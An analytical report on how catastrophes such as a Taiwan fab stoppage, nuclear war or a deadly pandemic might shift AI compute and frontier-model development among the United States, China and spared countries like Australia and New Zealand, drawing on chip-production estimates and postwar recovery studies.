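*Back to Trend* (Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues, 2022) used Mastercard payments in 47 economies to measure the move to online shopping. In the average economy, the online share of card spending peaked at 57% above its 2019 level. The share rose most when people stayed at home, and government support was linked to a larger rise when restrictions were tight. By April 2023 the share was 16% above its 2019 level, but only about one point above the 2018 and 2019 trend. With economies weighted by their spending, about a fifth of the jump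 remained.

Interest rates also rose in 2022, and the value of company takeovers and mergers in North America fell by 41% from its 2021 peak of $2.39 trillion, according to S&P Global. The largest technology companies had less need to borrow than most. *COVID-19 pandemic accelerates the monopoly position of Big Tech companies*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, put their financial assets at $740 billion and their debt at $295 billion. SOMO is critical of large corporations, but these totals come from ordinary balance-sheet items.

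### How much was already happening

These companies were already growing fast before COVID-19. Amazon's sales rose by about 20% in 2019. The next table compares its later sales with what it would have sold if that rate had continued.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales at the 2019 growth rate | $338 billion | $407 billion | $490 billion |
| Actual sales | $386 billion | $470 billion | $514 billion |
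| Difference | +14% | +15% | +5% |

By this measure, most of the extra sales had disappeared by 2022. Growth might have slowed without the pandemic, so the true effect could be larger. The growth of cloud computing is even harder to attribute to COVID-19. AWS grew by 37% in 2019, 30% in 2020, 37% in 2021 and 29% in 2022, which looks like the continuation of an earlier trend.

Espinosa-Torres and Ramirez-Cuellar (2023) tried to separate the two more formally in *The Effects of the Pandemic on Market Power and Profitability*. They forecast the profit rates of 3,611 listed American companies from each company's record up to 2019, then compared the forecasts with the actual rates. The average rate, weighted by sales, was 21.6% in 2021, 6.4 percentage points above the forecast.

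That gap is weak evidence for the pandemic's effect. The forecasting model starts from a company's recent profit rate and doesn't account for steady improvement, so a company whose profits were already rising would appear to have gained from COVID-19. The gap also includes the effects of government spending and cheap credit. When Espinosa-Torres and Ramirez-Cuellar, who works for Microsoft, tested the method on 2018 and 2019, its profit forecasts were off by more than a third for the median company. They found no clear link between a company's market share and the size of its gain in profitability, so the result doesn't show that dominant companies benefited most.

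Stock-market evidence also suggests that the pandemic mostly helped companies that were already ahead. McKinsey's *The impact of COVID-19 on capital markets, one year in* found that the biggest winners of 2020 had been outperforming the market for years. The economist Anton Korinek told UVA Darden that COVID-19 had greatly accelerated a three-decade trend of a few companies taking most of the rewards.

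### Who got chips during the shortage

During the pandemic, chip factories couldn't meet demand. When car sales collapsed in early 2020, carmakers' suppliers cancelled chip orders, Infobae (2021) reported. Quarterly vehicle shipments fell to 60% of their early-2019 level, while PC shipments later rose to more than 150% of theirs, according to SemiWiki. Makers of phones and game consoles took the factory capacity the car industry had given up.

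In the third quarter of 2020, one contract chipmaker advised all its customers to order more. Car-industry customers hesitated and were the last to ask for extra capacity, a source told the South China Morning Post. They were also much smaller customers than the electronics companies, which made it harder for them to get priority.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) drew on answers from more than 150 companies. Chip factories had been running at over 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020. Buyers' median stock of the scarcest chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. A buyer's factory with five days' stock would stand idle for more than two weeks if its supplier closed for three weeks. Carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars than expected in 2021.

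The worst shortages were of older chips used in cars, medical devices, broadband equipment and power control. AI servers also need power-control chips, so a data centre with plenty of processors could still be short of a part that costs a few dollars.

At first, chip buyers with large, early orders did better than those serving the greatest public need, but governments could change who was supplied first. After Taiwan's economy minister met chip executives in January 2021, TSMC said it was speeding up production for carmakers, according to NDTV. In case D, hyperscalers would have the advantages that phone makers had in 2020, but governments would have a stronger reason to put hospitals and power companies first.

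### What would fail in a deadlier pandemic

COVID-19 killed about 1.1 million Americans by the end of 2022, and roughly three-quarters of them were 65 or older. It killed a little over one in a thousand people of working age. A disease that killed one in ten would be more than 70 times as deadly to the workforce, so the companies' results from 2020 to 2022 are a very weak guide to it. These are the conditions most likely to fail:

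| What helped in 2020 and 2021 | Why it might fail in case D |
|---|---|
| Customers had money for online goods and advertising | Many families would lose an earner, and spending would shift to food, fuel and medicine |
| Governments could borrow to support incomes | Tax receipts would fall, and extra money would mostly raise prices if there was little to buy |
| Lenders expected a recovery | They couldn't tell which borrowers would survive |
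| Warehouse and delivery staff came to work | Many would stay away from a job that might kill them |
| Office staff could work from home | Their electricity and internet would depend on missing repair crews |
| Grids, ports and fabs reopened quickly | They would have to replace dead specialists, who take years to train |

Losing access to credit would hurt large technology companies more now than in 2020. Amazon (2022) reported that in 2020 its operations brought in $31 billion more cash than it spent on buildings and equipment. Today every hyperscaler except Microsoft spends more on these than its operations bring in, so a freeze in lending would make them cancel many new data centres.

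Amazon already had hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots in 2020, but it still met the surge in orders by adding 810,000 employees in two years. It could do this because it had money and there were people to hire. Even so, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, blamed labour shortages for higher costs in late 2021.

Overtime gives a rough idea of where money would stop helping. If staff normally work 40 hours a week and the survivors work *h* hours, they can cover the loss of a share *d* of their colleagues, where

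*d* = 1 − 40/*h*

A crew that goes from a 40-hour week to a 48-hour week can cover the loss of 17% of its workers, and a 60-hour week covers 33%. Few crews could keep up 60 hours for months, so the practical limit is probably around 20 to 25%. To replace larger losses, a company could outbid other employers for electricians or drivers, but it would be taking them from the power and food suppliers it depended on.

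Having more cash and automation would therefore probably stop helping once about a quarter of the workers in power, fuel, food and repairs were missing for several months. A disease could cause that by killing 10% of them and keeping 15% of the survivors away from work. This threshold is a guess that treats workers as interchangeable, but a small specialist team could fail much earlier. Closing less essential industries, however, would free some workers and electricity.

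### Would more automated companies gain even more?

Companies have much better AI and robots than they had in 2020, and some data centres now have their own power plants. Machines that can replace workers become more valuable when workers are scarce. Robots don't catch diseases, and AI agents could do some of sick employees' programming and customer service work. A company with all these advantages might pull further ahead of its rivals than any did during COVID-19.

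This is plausible for a pandemic that stays below the threshold, but a private power plant still needs fuel. A 100-megawatt data centre running on diesel would burn about 600,000 litres a day, which would fill nearly 20 tanker lorries. Most large sites would use gas, which depends on pipeline crews and gas fields. AI agents can't replace a broken cooling pump by themselves, and robots need mechanics and spare parts.

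Preparation could therefore matter more than cash reserves. Before the pandemic, a company could buy a year's spare parts, a secure fuel supply and housing for a healthy crew and their families. The same money might buy very little once every other company and government wanted those things too.

A company could also take the lead in AI without making a profit, as long as it kept more of its processors running than its rivals did. Developers that rent their processors would find this harder, because they might still owe rent after many of their customers had stopped paying.

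## The United States and China compared

After most catastrophes the United States would have far more processors than China, while China would have more factories, power stations and people to rebuild with. A report from the bank JPMorganChase describes a similar split in peacetime, with the United States ahead in frontier models and advanced compute, and China strong in energy infrastructure and parts of the hardware supply chain.

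Either country would need only a small share of its existing hardware to resume frontier work. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about five months. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, as recent growth implies, such a cluster would be about 0.3% of the American stock or 2% of the Chinese stock. Keeping one large site powered, connected and staffed would be harder, as would replacing its processors later. The table compares the resources each country now has for these tasks.

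| Input | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that could survive | 72% of the compute supplied since 2022, at many sites | About 10%, at fewer large sites |
| Domestic chipmaking | Leading-edge fabs, but most AI memory and packaging come from Asia | Weaker chips and scarce memory, made with many foreign machines |
| Electricity | Plenty of gas, but long waits for large transformers | More than twice the generation, and its own equipment makers |
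| Manufacturing | About a sixth of world output | Nearly 30% |
| Food | Large grain exports | Very large grain reserves, but heavy soybean imports |
| Population spread | 340 million people, with AI researchers concentrated around San Francisco | 1.4 billion people, nearly all in the eastern half of the country |
| Government continuity | A legal line of succession and 50 state governments | Party committees in every county, but no named successor to Xi Jinping |
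| Allies | Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which have key chip industries | Few allies, none with a leading-edge chip industry |

### Huawei and its foreign memory

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips and increasingly relies on SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, to manufacture them. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's estimated output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the most favorable extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU processors at 2 million H100-equivalents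 in a single quarter of 2026.

Huawei's biggest shortage is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch's median estimate divides the year's production like this:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

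About a third of the chips therefore use foreign memory. Because the 910C is faster than the 950, those chips provide more than two-fifths of the computing power. Without them, Huawei would have made roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and three-quarters of the remaining chips would have had the slower memory, which is adequate for processing a model's input but slows the model down when it generates an answer.

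Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before American controls took effect, and Epoch expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly but from a very low base. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch roughly estimates 12 to 18 million in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory.

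These percentages would mean much less if a catastrophe stopped Nvidia's production. Nvidia depends on TSMC's fabs and on memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Micron is American but has made its high-bandwidth memory mainly in Taiwan and Japan. If the United States lost its Asian suppliers, it might produce no complete AI processors for several years. China would then be the larger producer even if it made only half a million H100-equivalents a year.

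China would have trouble keeping up that production, though. Because SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines, Epoch expects it to stay at roughly the 5-nanometre level or worse until at least the end of the decade, with about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC's best processes. SMIC's existing machines come largely from Dutch, Japanese and American companies, so a US-Russia war that also destroyed Europe's industry would cut off many of its spare parts.

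Software is another weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's. If Nvidia's chips became unavailable, Chinese developers would have to solve these problems, and some are already trying. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). Those chips would have about as much computing power as 80,000 Nvidia H100s, in theory enough to train a model like Grok 4 in six months.

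China could also add to its stock by buying American chips, and any delivered before a war would still be in China afterwards. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to approve sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip ever cleared for China. He thinks the export controls should remain.

### Power stations and factories

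Chinese AI hardware uses more electricity for the same work. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is around 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, nearly twice the figure for OpenAI's compute. This difference in efficiency helps explain why estimates of China's share differ. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts the Chinese share at about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts.

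China can supply the extra power. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in 2024 it added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, while the United States added about 50. All the world's AI data centres need around 30 gigawatts. Much of the new Chinese capacity is solar, which would produce less if soot blocked the sunlight. But coal provides more than half of China's electricity, and about nine-tenths of that coal comes from Chinese mines.

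China also has the factories to repair a damaged grid. By a common industry estimate, it has about 60% of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity. New factories in the United States might not end its dependence on Chinese industry. ITIF's *Internal Value Chains Remain Dependent on China Even as Multinationals Shift Production* (2026) argues that many multinationals now building plants in America still rely on process know-how, skilled staff and intellectual property in China. ITIF is a Washington think tank that favours a more active industrial policy, and its report covers advanced manufacturing in general, so it is only indirect evidence about transformers.

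Some of the weak points are ordinary parts, such as printed circuit boards. About half of the world's supply comes from China, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025). The commission, which advises Congress, warns that losing these boards would probably shut down electronics manufacturing in several American industries. AI servers need them as well as processors, so the United States could have finished chips in Arizona but no boards to mount them on.

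Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) concludes that the United States would need a coalition to match China's scale. In case A, that coalition might survive, except for Taiwan. In case B, a US-Russia nuclear exchange could badly damage America's European allies, and Japan and South Korea might prefer to trade with an intact China.

China's manufacturing strength also makes it vulnerable to chip shortages, because its factories use enormous numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American one. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, the Chinese government might have to choose between using chips from Chinese fabs for AI and keeping car and electronics factories open.

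### People, food and government

China's rural population, roughly 460 million, is larger than the whole population of the United States. Even a catastrophe that killed half of China's people would leave more survivors than the United States now has people. Those survivors could help rebuild power lines and factories, but most could not train a frontier model. More than nine in ten Chinese people live in roughly the eastern 43 per cent of the country, as do the staff of nearly every leading Chinese AI developer. SMIC's and CXMT's main fabs are also there.

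China's grain reserves would be valuable in the first year. American agriculture officials estimate that China holds about half of the world's stored wheat and more than half of its maize. China imports around 100 million tonnes of soybeans a year, mostly for animal feed, so losing those imports would reduce meat supplies before it caused hunger. The reserves could feed China through a short disruption to trade, but would run out during the long famine that some nuclear winter models predict.

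Lost parts of the American government would be easier to replace than lost parts of China's. US law sets out who takes over if the president dies, and governors could run their states and command their own National Guard troops. China's leaders are concentrated in Beijing, and an attack that killed them could start a succession struggle, although local Party officials could still distribute food and give orders to companies. This weakness would hardly matter in case B, where Beijing is untouched.

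### How countries recovered from earlier wars

In *The War Ledger* (1980), the best-known study of postwar recovery, the political scientists A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler compared what each country produced after the two world wars with what it would have produced if its pre-war growth had continued. The defeated powers fell far behind at first, but then grew unusually fast and returned to their old growth path within about 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler called this the phoenix factor.

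A country that lost half its output would have to grow about 3.5 percentage points faster than before to return to its earlier growth path in 20 years. If it lost 90%, it would have to grow about 12 points faster. West Germany and Japan managed something like the 3.5-point increase after 1945, but no large modern economy has achieved a 12-point increase.

The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied 114 Japanese cities and found that those bombed in the Second World War generally regained their place in the ranking of city sizes within about 15 years. Nagasaki returned to its pre-war growth trend by about 1960 and Hiroshima by about 1975. They later found that cities usually recovered their pre-war industries too. This suggests that AI companies might return to San Francisco or Hangzhou after a war, if enough of the country survived, instead of settling wherever the surviving servers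 were.

But regaining output did not mean regaining leadership. Germany rebuilt its economy, but the science departments that had lost their best people did not recover. And if the loser took twenty years to return to its old growth path, a rival that had kept working could build transformative AI long before then.

American analysts during the Cold War were less confident about recovery from a nuclear attack. In 1963 Sidney Winter, an economist at the RAND Corporation, described survivors as being in a race to restore production before their stored food, fuel and spare parts ran out. If they failed, output would keep falling even though many factories were still standing.

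The Office of Technology Assessment used the same idea in its 1979 report. It cited government studies estimating that an all-out exchange would kill 35 to 77% of Americans within the first month, compared with 20 to 40% of Soviet citizens. The Soviet estimates were lower because more of the population lived in the countryside, and American weapons were smaller and produced less fallout. The office would not predict whether either economy would recover. It thought the outcome would depend partly on how well the survivors organised themselves, which can't be calculated from blast damage.

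Arthur Katz, who had studied nuclear attacks on the American economy for a congressional committee, argued in *Life After Nuclear War* (1982) that counting surviving factories made recovery look too easy, because each factory depended on others for parts and fuel. Refugees, untreated injuries and distrust of the authorities could also keep people from the work planners expected of them. The chip industry of 2026 has longer supply chains than the industries Katz studied, so his warning probably applies to it more strongly.

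### Why nuclear damage could be different

When Germany and Japan rebuilt after World War II, the richest country, the United States, was undamaged. It sold them machinery, gave them aid and opened its markets to their exports. After a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, China might be the only large economy able to give the United States similar help, and its government might not want to.

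The bombing of the 1940s also left West Germany and Japan with equipment and skilled workers to rebuild with. By most estimates, West Germany had more industrial equipment in 1945 than in 1936, because wartime investment exceeded the losses from bombing. Millions of people left Japan's cities before or during the raids and later returned with their skills. A large nuclear attack with little warning could kill skilled workers and destroy their equipment within the same hour.

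Fallout could keep repair crews away from a power station for weeks or months, and crops could fail in regions that no weapon hit. Japan's cities also recovered with help from the surrounding countryside, which had suffered much less. An exchange that hit hundreds of cities at once might leave too few undamaged places to support the rest.

The phoenix factor would still be a reasonable guide to a smaller war, such as an attack that destroyed a dozen American cities but left most of the grid, the farms and trade with Asia intact. It offers little help with an exchange of 2,000 warheads, because none of the wars in Organski and Kugler's data caused damage as sudden or as widespread.

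### Could a spared China end up dominant?

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term risks of AI and other technologies, has argued that a war between NATO and Russia could do that. He was replying, in an online discussion in early 2024, to a post that put the yearly chance of nuclear war causing human extinction at about one in 170 billion. Shulman agreed that extinction was unlikely. He had reached the same conclusion about the arsenals of the time in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"* (2020), though he warned that far larger arsenals could change it. But in 2024 he objected that counting only extinctions misses what a war would do to the balance of power.

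In his scenario, the war largely destroys the NATO economies and their chip supply chains. China then dominates the world just as very powerful AI arrives, and its government uses AI to help make that dominance permanent. Shulman pointed out that the argument does not depend on a severe nuclear winter. A mild one would strengthen it, since China would be better able to feed itself.

The post accepted that these considerations were relevant but replied that the United States might attack China too rather than give up its position as the leading power. It also said there had been little research on how likely lasting domination was, or how much it would matter whether powerful AI came from China or the West. It said it would not be surprising if the chance of a nuclear war leading to permanent AI-backed rule was below one in 100 million this century. Shulman agreed that academic journals had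 published little on AI developed by dictatorships but did not consider permanent rule a remote possibility if China led AGI development.

The one-in-100-million figure looks far too low. The same post used a forecast of a 29% chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon in war before 2050. Everything else in Shulman's scenario would then need a combined chance of less than one in 29 million for the final figure to be right. Yet a US-Russia war that spares China is one of the more obvious forms a nuclear war could take. Another participant similarly criticized the extinction estimate, pointing out that bankers' models before 2008 gave mortgage securities almost no chance of failing together. Most of the danger may come from the possibility that the model is wrong when it produces such a small probability.

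A stronger reply is that the United States might strike China too. In the early 1960s, the American war plan would have hit China along with the Soviet Union even if China had taken no part in the war. Current plans are secret. Surviving American submarines could carry out such a strike, but China has about 600 warheads and could retaliate against what was left of the United States. That would give a president trying to save the survivors a powerful reason not to attack China.

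Shulman's scenario also depends on China turning its position into AI leadership fairly quickly. The destruction of NATO's chip supply chain would also remove companies that SMIC relies on, such as ASML and the American chip equipment makers. China would be well ahead of its ruined rivals, but might get fewer new chips each year than before the war.

### How long overtaking would take

The following example estimates when China would have more working AI compute than a badly damaged United States. These are the assumptions:

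- A US-Russia war happens at the end of 2026. The United States then has 36 million H100-equivalents and China 5 million, which are their 72% and 10% shares of a world total of 50 million.
- Half of the American processors survive, which leaves 18 million. China loses none.
- The American grid can power 20% of the survivors at first, and another 20 percentage points each year. It can power all of them after four years, about the longest current wait for a large transformer.
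- Both countries lose 9% of their processors each year.
- The United States makes no new AI chips, and neither country gets any from Taiwan or elsewhere.
- China makes 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first year, roughly what Huawei could have made in 2026 without foreign memory. Its output then doubles every year.

China's stock each year is 0.91 times the previous year's stock, plus that year's new chips. The working American stock after *t* years is 18 × 0.91ᵗ × the share that has power. Stocks below are in millions of H100-equivalents.

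| Years after the war | New Chinese chips that year | China's stock | American processors with power | Working American stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.0 | 20% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 40% | 6.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.6 | 60% | 8.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 7.1 | 80% | 10.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 10.5 | 100% | 12.3 |
| 5 | 8 | 17.5 | 100% | 11.2 |

The lead changes hands more than once. China is ahead on the day after the war because most American processors have no electricity. The United States regains the lead within a year as power returns, and China overtakes it for good in the fifth year. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

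| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Only a quarter of American processors survive | China leads throughout |
| 80% survive, all with power from the start | China overtakes in the sixth year |
| China starts with 2.5 million instead of 5 million | China still overtakes in the fifth year |
| Chinese output stays at 500,000 a year | China overtakes for good in the 13th year |
| The United States makes 3 million a year from the third year | China overtakes in the sixth year |
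| China buys 6 million from Taiwan in the first year | China leads throughout |

The date depends far more on how fast Chinese production grows than on the size of China's initial stock. If output doubled every year, it would reach 4 million in 2030, well below Epoch's optimistic figure of 12 to 18 million, which assumes a world at peace. If SMIC couldn't get parts for its machines, output might not grow at all.

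Taiwan could matter even more. It would be undamaged in case B, and the American government might be too weak to enforce its export controls. If TSMC could still get memory and materials, and sold Chinese customers six million H100-equivalents, only about a fifth of what the world added in 2026, China would not have to wait for Huawei to make them.

### How soon each could return to the frontier

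These times are rough guesses at how long each country might take to domestically train another model at about the pre-war frontier.

| Case | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A. Taiwan's fabs stop | No real interruption | No real interruption |
| B, with most American cities spared | A few months to two years | Little interruption, unless food runs short |
| B, with American cities and grids hit | 5 to 15 years | Months with little soot, 3 to 10 years in a severe famine |
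| C. Both countries' cities hit | 5 to 20 years | 5 to 20 years |
| D, killing about a tenth of workers | Six months to three years | Six months to three years |

In case B, the choice of targets could matter as much as the number of warheads. An attack on American missile silos might leave both San Francisco and the newest AI campuses standing. The United States could then resume training models while its government was still dealing with fallout in the Midwest. If the attack hit large cities instead, the few surviving researchers might be able to use an American data centre abroad years before they could work at home.

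Case C would probably hurt China more. By recent estimates, the United States deploys about 1,700 strategic warheads, nearly three times China's entire arsenal, and China would probably use some of its warheads on American missile fields and bases. The United States would also start with more hardware spread over more sites. China's manufacturing advantage would help little if American warheads had destroyed the eastern cities where most of its factories are. But if Russia joined in on China's side, the United States could be damaged just as badly.

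Case D is the hardest to predict. China could draw electricians and mechanics from a much larger population, and its government has recent experience confining whole cities. The United States would have about seven times as many processors as China, so it could lose the staff for most of its data centres and still match China's total. If the disease killed similar shares of people in both countries, the United States would probably resume frontier work with more compute than China, provided its power companies could keep enough trained crews alive.

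## Australia, New Zealand and other countries outside the war

If a nuclear war ruined the United States, China or both, the best-fed surviving countries might have almost no AI industry. Australia and New Zealand do best in most studies of where people would survive, but neither can make modern processors. India and the Gulf states have more of what AI needs but are less certain to escape the catastrophe.

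### The island rankings

Boyd and Wilson, two New Zealand researchers on catastrophic risk, looked for island countries that could remain industrial societies if soot or volcanic dust blocked the sun. They applied the harvest losses from nuclear winter crop models to each island's food production and selected those that could still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person a day. In the worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot, only five of 38 islands met this threshold: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Indonesia, the Philippines and Mauritius met it only in scenarios with less soot.

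Boyd and Wilson then ranked these eight islands on 13 indicators, including food, energy, infrastructure, political stability, education and health security, and averaged the ranks. The table shows some of the results for the top four.

| | Australia | New Zealand | Iceland | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food in the worst case, kilocalories per person a day | 9,483 | 4,000 | 3,486 | 1,854 |
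| Energy produced, as a share of energy used | 320% | 76% | 88% | 184% |
| Manufacturing index (China = 1) | 0.042 | 0.0079 | 0.00057 | 0.052 |
| Yearly military spending | $27.5 billion | $3.0 billion | None | $9.4 billion |
| Average rank | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

These figures come from a 2022 preprint. The peer-reviewed version updated some of them without changing the main conclusions.

Even in the worst case, Australia could feed 85 million people besides its own population. It also has an energy surplus, but this consists of coal and gas. The country has only two oil refineries and imports most of its petrol and diesel.

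Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, compared 20 island states and ranked the same three highest, with Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. COVID-19 later gave some support to the idea of island refuges. According to Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021.

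Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, pandemics, infrastructure failure and other global catastrophes. Australia was the only country named in that literature as resilient to all three of the review's broad types of catastrophe. For events that block the sun, they put Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand next, and also saw strengths in Uruguay and Chile. They were unsure about Iceland, which is far enough north to cool sharply.

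The review is weaker confirmation than it seems, because it combines counts of how often researchers mention a country with the reviewers' own inferences, and Boyd is a co-author. Jehn and colleagues say their list is illustrative, not a definitive ranking.

### New Zealand without imports

New Zealand has studied how it would survive a nuclear war more closely than most countries have. In 1986 and 1987, a three-person team asked more than 300 people and organisations what would happen in their field after a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. The team assumed that no bomb hit New Zealand and that all its trade with the northern hemisphere stopped. *Nuclear War Impacts on Distant, Non-Combatant Countries* (Green, 2024) updates that work.

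The main danger was the loss of trade. Rough estimates suggested employment could fall by 40 to 50% almost immediately. New Zealand imports all its lubricating oil and ball bearings, most of its machinery, and the spare parts for it. Boyd and Wilson add that companies often fly in foreign experts to repair essential equipment.

Diesel would probably run out first. New Zealand closed its only refinery in 2022, and Adapt Research, Boyd's consultancy, estimates that the country uses more than 3.7 billion litres of diesel a year, or about 10 million litres a day. RNZ (2026) reported that the country had 54 days' supply on 1 March, but more than half of it was still on ships. If imports stopped completely, the fuel already ashore might last three to four weeks.

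The war in Iran then disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. In May the prime minister said New Zealand had still been able to buy enough fuel (Lynch, 2026, *Government finalises fuel contingency plan as rationing pushed to “last resort”*). The disruption was a mild test because Asian refineries were still operating and tankers still arrived. Boyd told Scoop that the foreign ministry had modelled the same scenario in July 2025, so the country was unprepared despite having had warning.

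Electricity is New Zealand's great strength. Hydroelectric dams supply about 58% of it and geothermal plants 18%, and experts told the 1987 team that the dams should run for two years without major problems. But if a nuclear explosion high above the region caused an electromagnetic pulse, the experts estimated that engineers could restore about a quarter of the grid in two to ten days and only 40 to 50% after a year.

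### What these countries have for AI

None of the safest countries has enough AI hardware to rival the United States or China today. Information about their processors is patchy, so this table gives only a rough comparison.

| Country | Data centres | Electricity | Specialists | Chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Large American cloud sites, with AI campuses planned | Coal, gas, solar and wind | Strong universities, few frontier researchers | Almost none |
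| New Zealand | A few cloud sites, mainly in Auckland | Mostly hydro and geothermal | Small research groups | None at scale |
| Brazil | The most in South America, with more planned | Mostly hydro | Large universities and an aircraft industry | Some packaging |
| Argentina | Few, but OpenAI has discussed a 500-megawatt project | Gas, hydro and nuclear | Experienced nuclear and satellite engineers | Almost none |
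| Chile | Google, Microsoft and Amazon sites around Santiago | Solar, hydro and some coal | A small national AI centre | None at scale |
| Iceland | Small sites, some built for bitcoin mining | Almost all hydro and geothermal | Fewer than 400,000 people in total | None |

Australia's grid operator estimated that data centres used about 4 terawatt-hours in the year to mid-2025, or about 450 megawatts on average. If a quarter of that went to AI processors, which is a guess, Australia would have had roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. In theory that is enough to train a model like Grok 4, but the processors were spread across many sites. In December 2025, OpenAI and the Australian company NextDC announced plans for a 550-megawatt campus in Sydney, which could hold several times as many processors.

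Electricity would be easier to find than processors. Green suggests that New Zealand could free up electricity after a war by closing its aluminium smelter, which can draw about 570 megawatts, enough to run about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Iceland uses most of its electricity for smelting and could free up more in the same way.

New Zealand's communications are vulnerable because almost all of its overseas traffic travels through five undersea cables, which run only to Australia and the United States. Green wrote in 2024 that effectively all of the country's cloud computing was located in the United States. Microsoft and Amazon have since opened data centres in Auckland, which could keep more services running if the cables failed.

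### Why surviving is not enough to make a processor

The island rankings use averages, so a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on another. Manufacturing counts for a thirteenth of the total, the same as internet use. Iceland, for example, ranks third even though its manufacturing score is less than a thousandth of China's.

A country can't train an AI model without processors, however large its food surplus. Jehn and colleagues point out that breweries and paper mills could switch to making food in an emergency, and American car factories made fighter planes in the Second World War. But no existing factory in Australia or New Zealand could switch to making AI processors.

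Money alone wouldn't quickly give New Zealand a leading-edge chip fab. In 2024 TSMC put the cost of its first three Arizona fabs at more than $65 billion, so one such fab would cost about 8% of New Zealand's yearly output. The country would also need the foreign machines, materials and experienced engineers that every leading-edge fab depends on.

Older chips would be more realistic for a country with some chip industry. India's Tata group is building a fab in Gujarat for 28-nanometre and older chips. Google's first TPU, made with a 28-nanometre process in 2015, had about a twentieth of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so matching 100,000 H100s would take more than two million of these TPUs. They could also only run models, not train them. Designers could make better 28-nanometre chips now, but a country limited to this technology would struggle to train anything near the frontier.

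### Larger countries that might be spared

The countries with more AI hardware or industry are harder to classify. This table gives a judgement for each case.

| Country | A. War stops Taiwan's fabs | B. US-Russia nuclear war | C. US-China nuclear war | D. Deadly pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Spared | Spared | Spared | Possibly spared if borders close early |
| Australia | Spared if it stays out | Cities probably spared, bases at risk | Bases and perhaps cities at risk | Possibly spared if borders close early |
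| Argentina, Brazil, Chile | Spared | Spared | Spared | Not spared |
| Iceland | Spared | At risk as a NATO member | Probably spared | Possibly spared if borders close early |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Spared unless fighting spreads | Spared only if food imports continue | The same | Not spared |
| India | Probably spared | Spared unless it fights Pakistan or China | Less certain, because of its rivalry with China | Not spared |
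| Malaysia and Singapore | Exposed to disrupted shipping | Probably spared | At risk if fighting reaches South-East Asia | Not spared |

The Gulf has the strongest claim to lead based on hardware. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, are nearly complete. An executive of a state-owned AI company said work there did not stop after Iran attacked Amazon's data centres. An estimate in Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026* implies that this phase would hold about 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each is rated at about two and a half times an H100, so the total is roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents.

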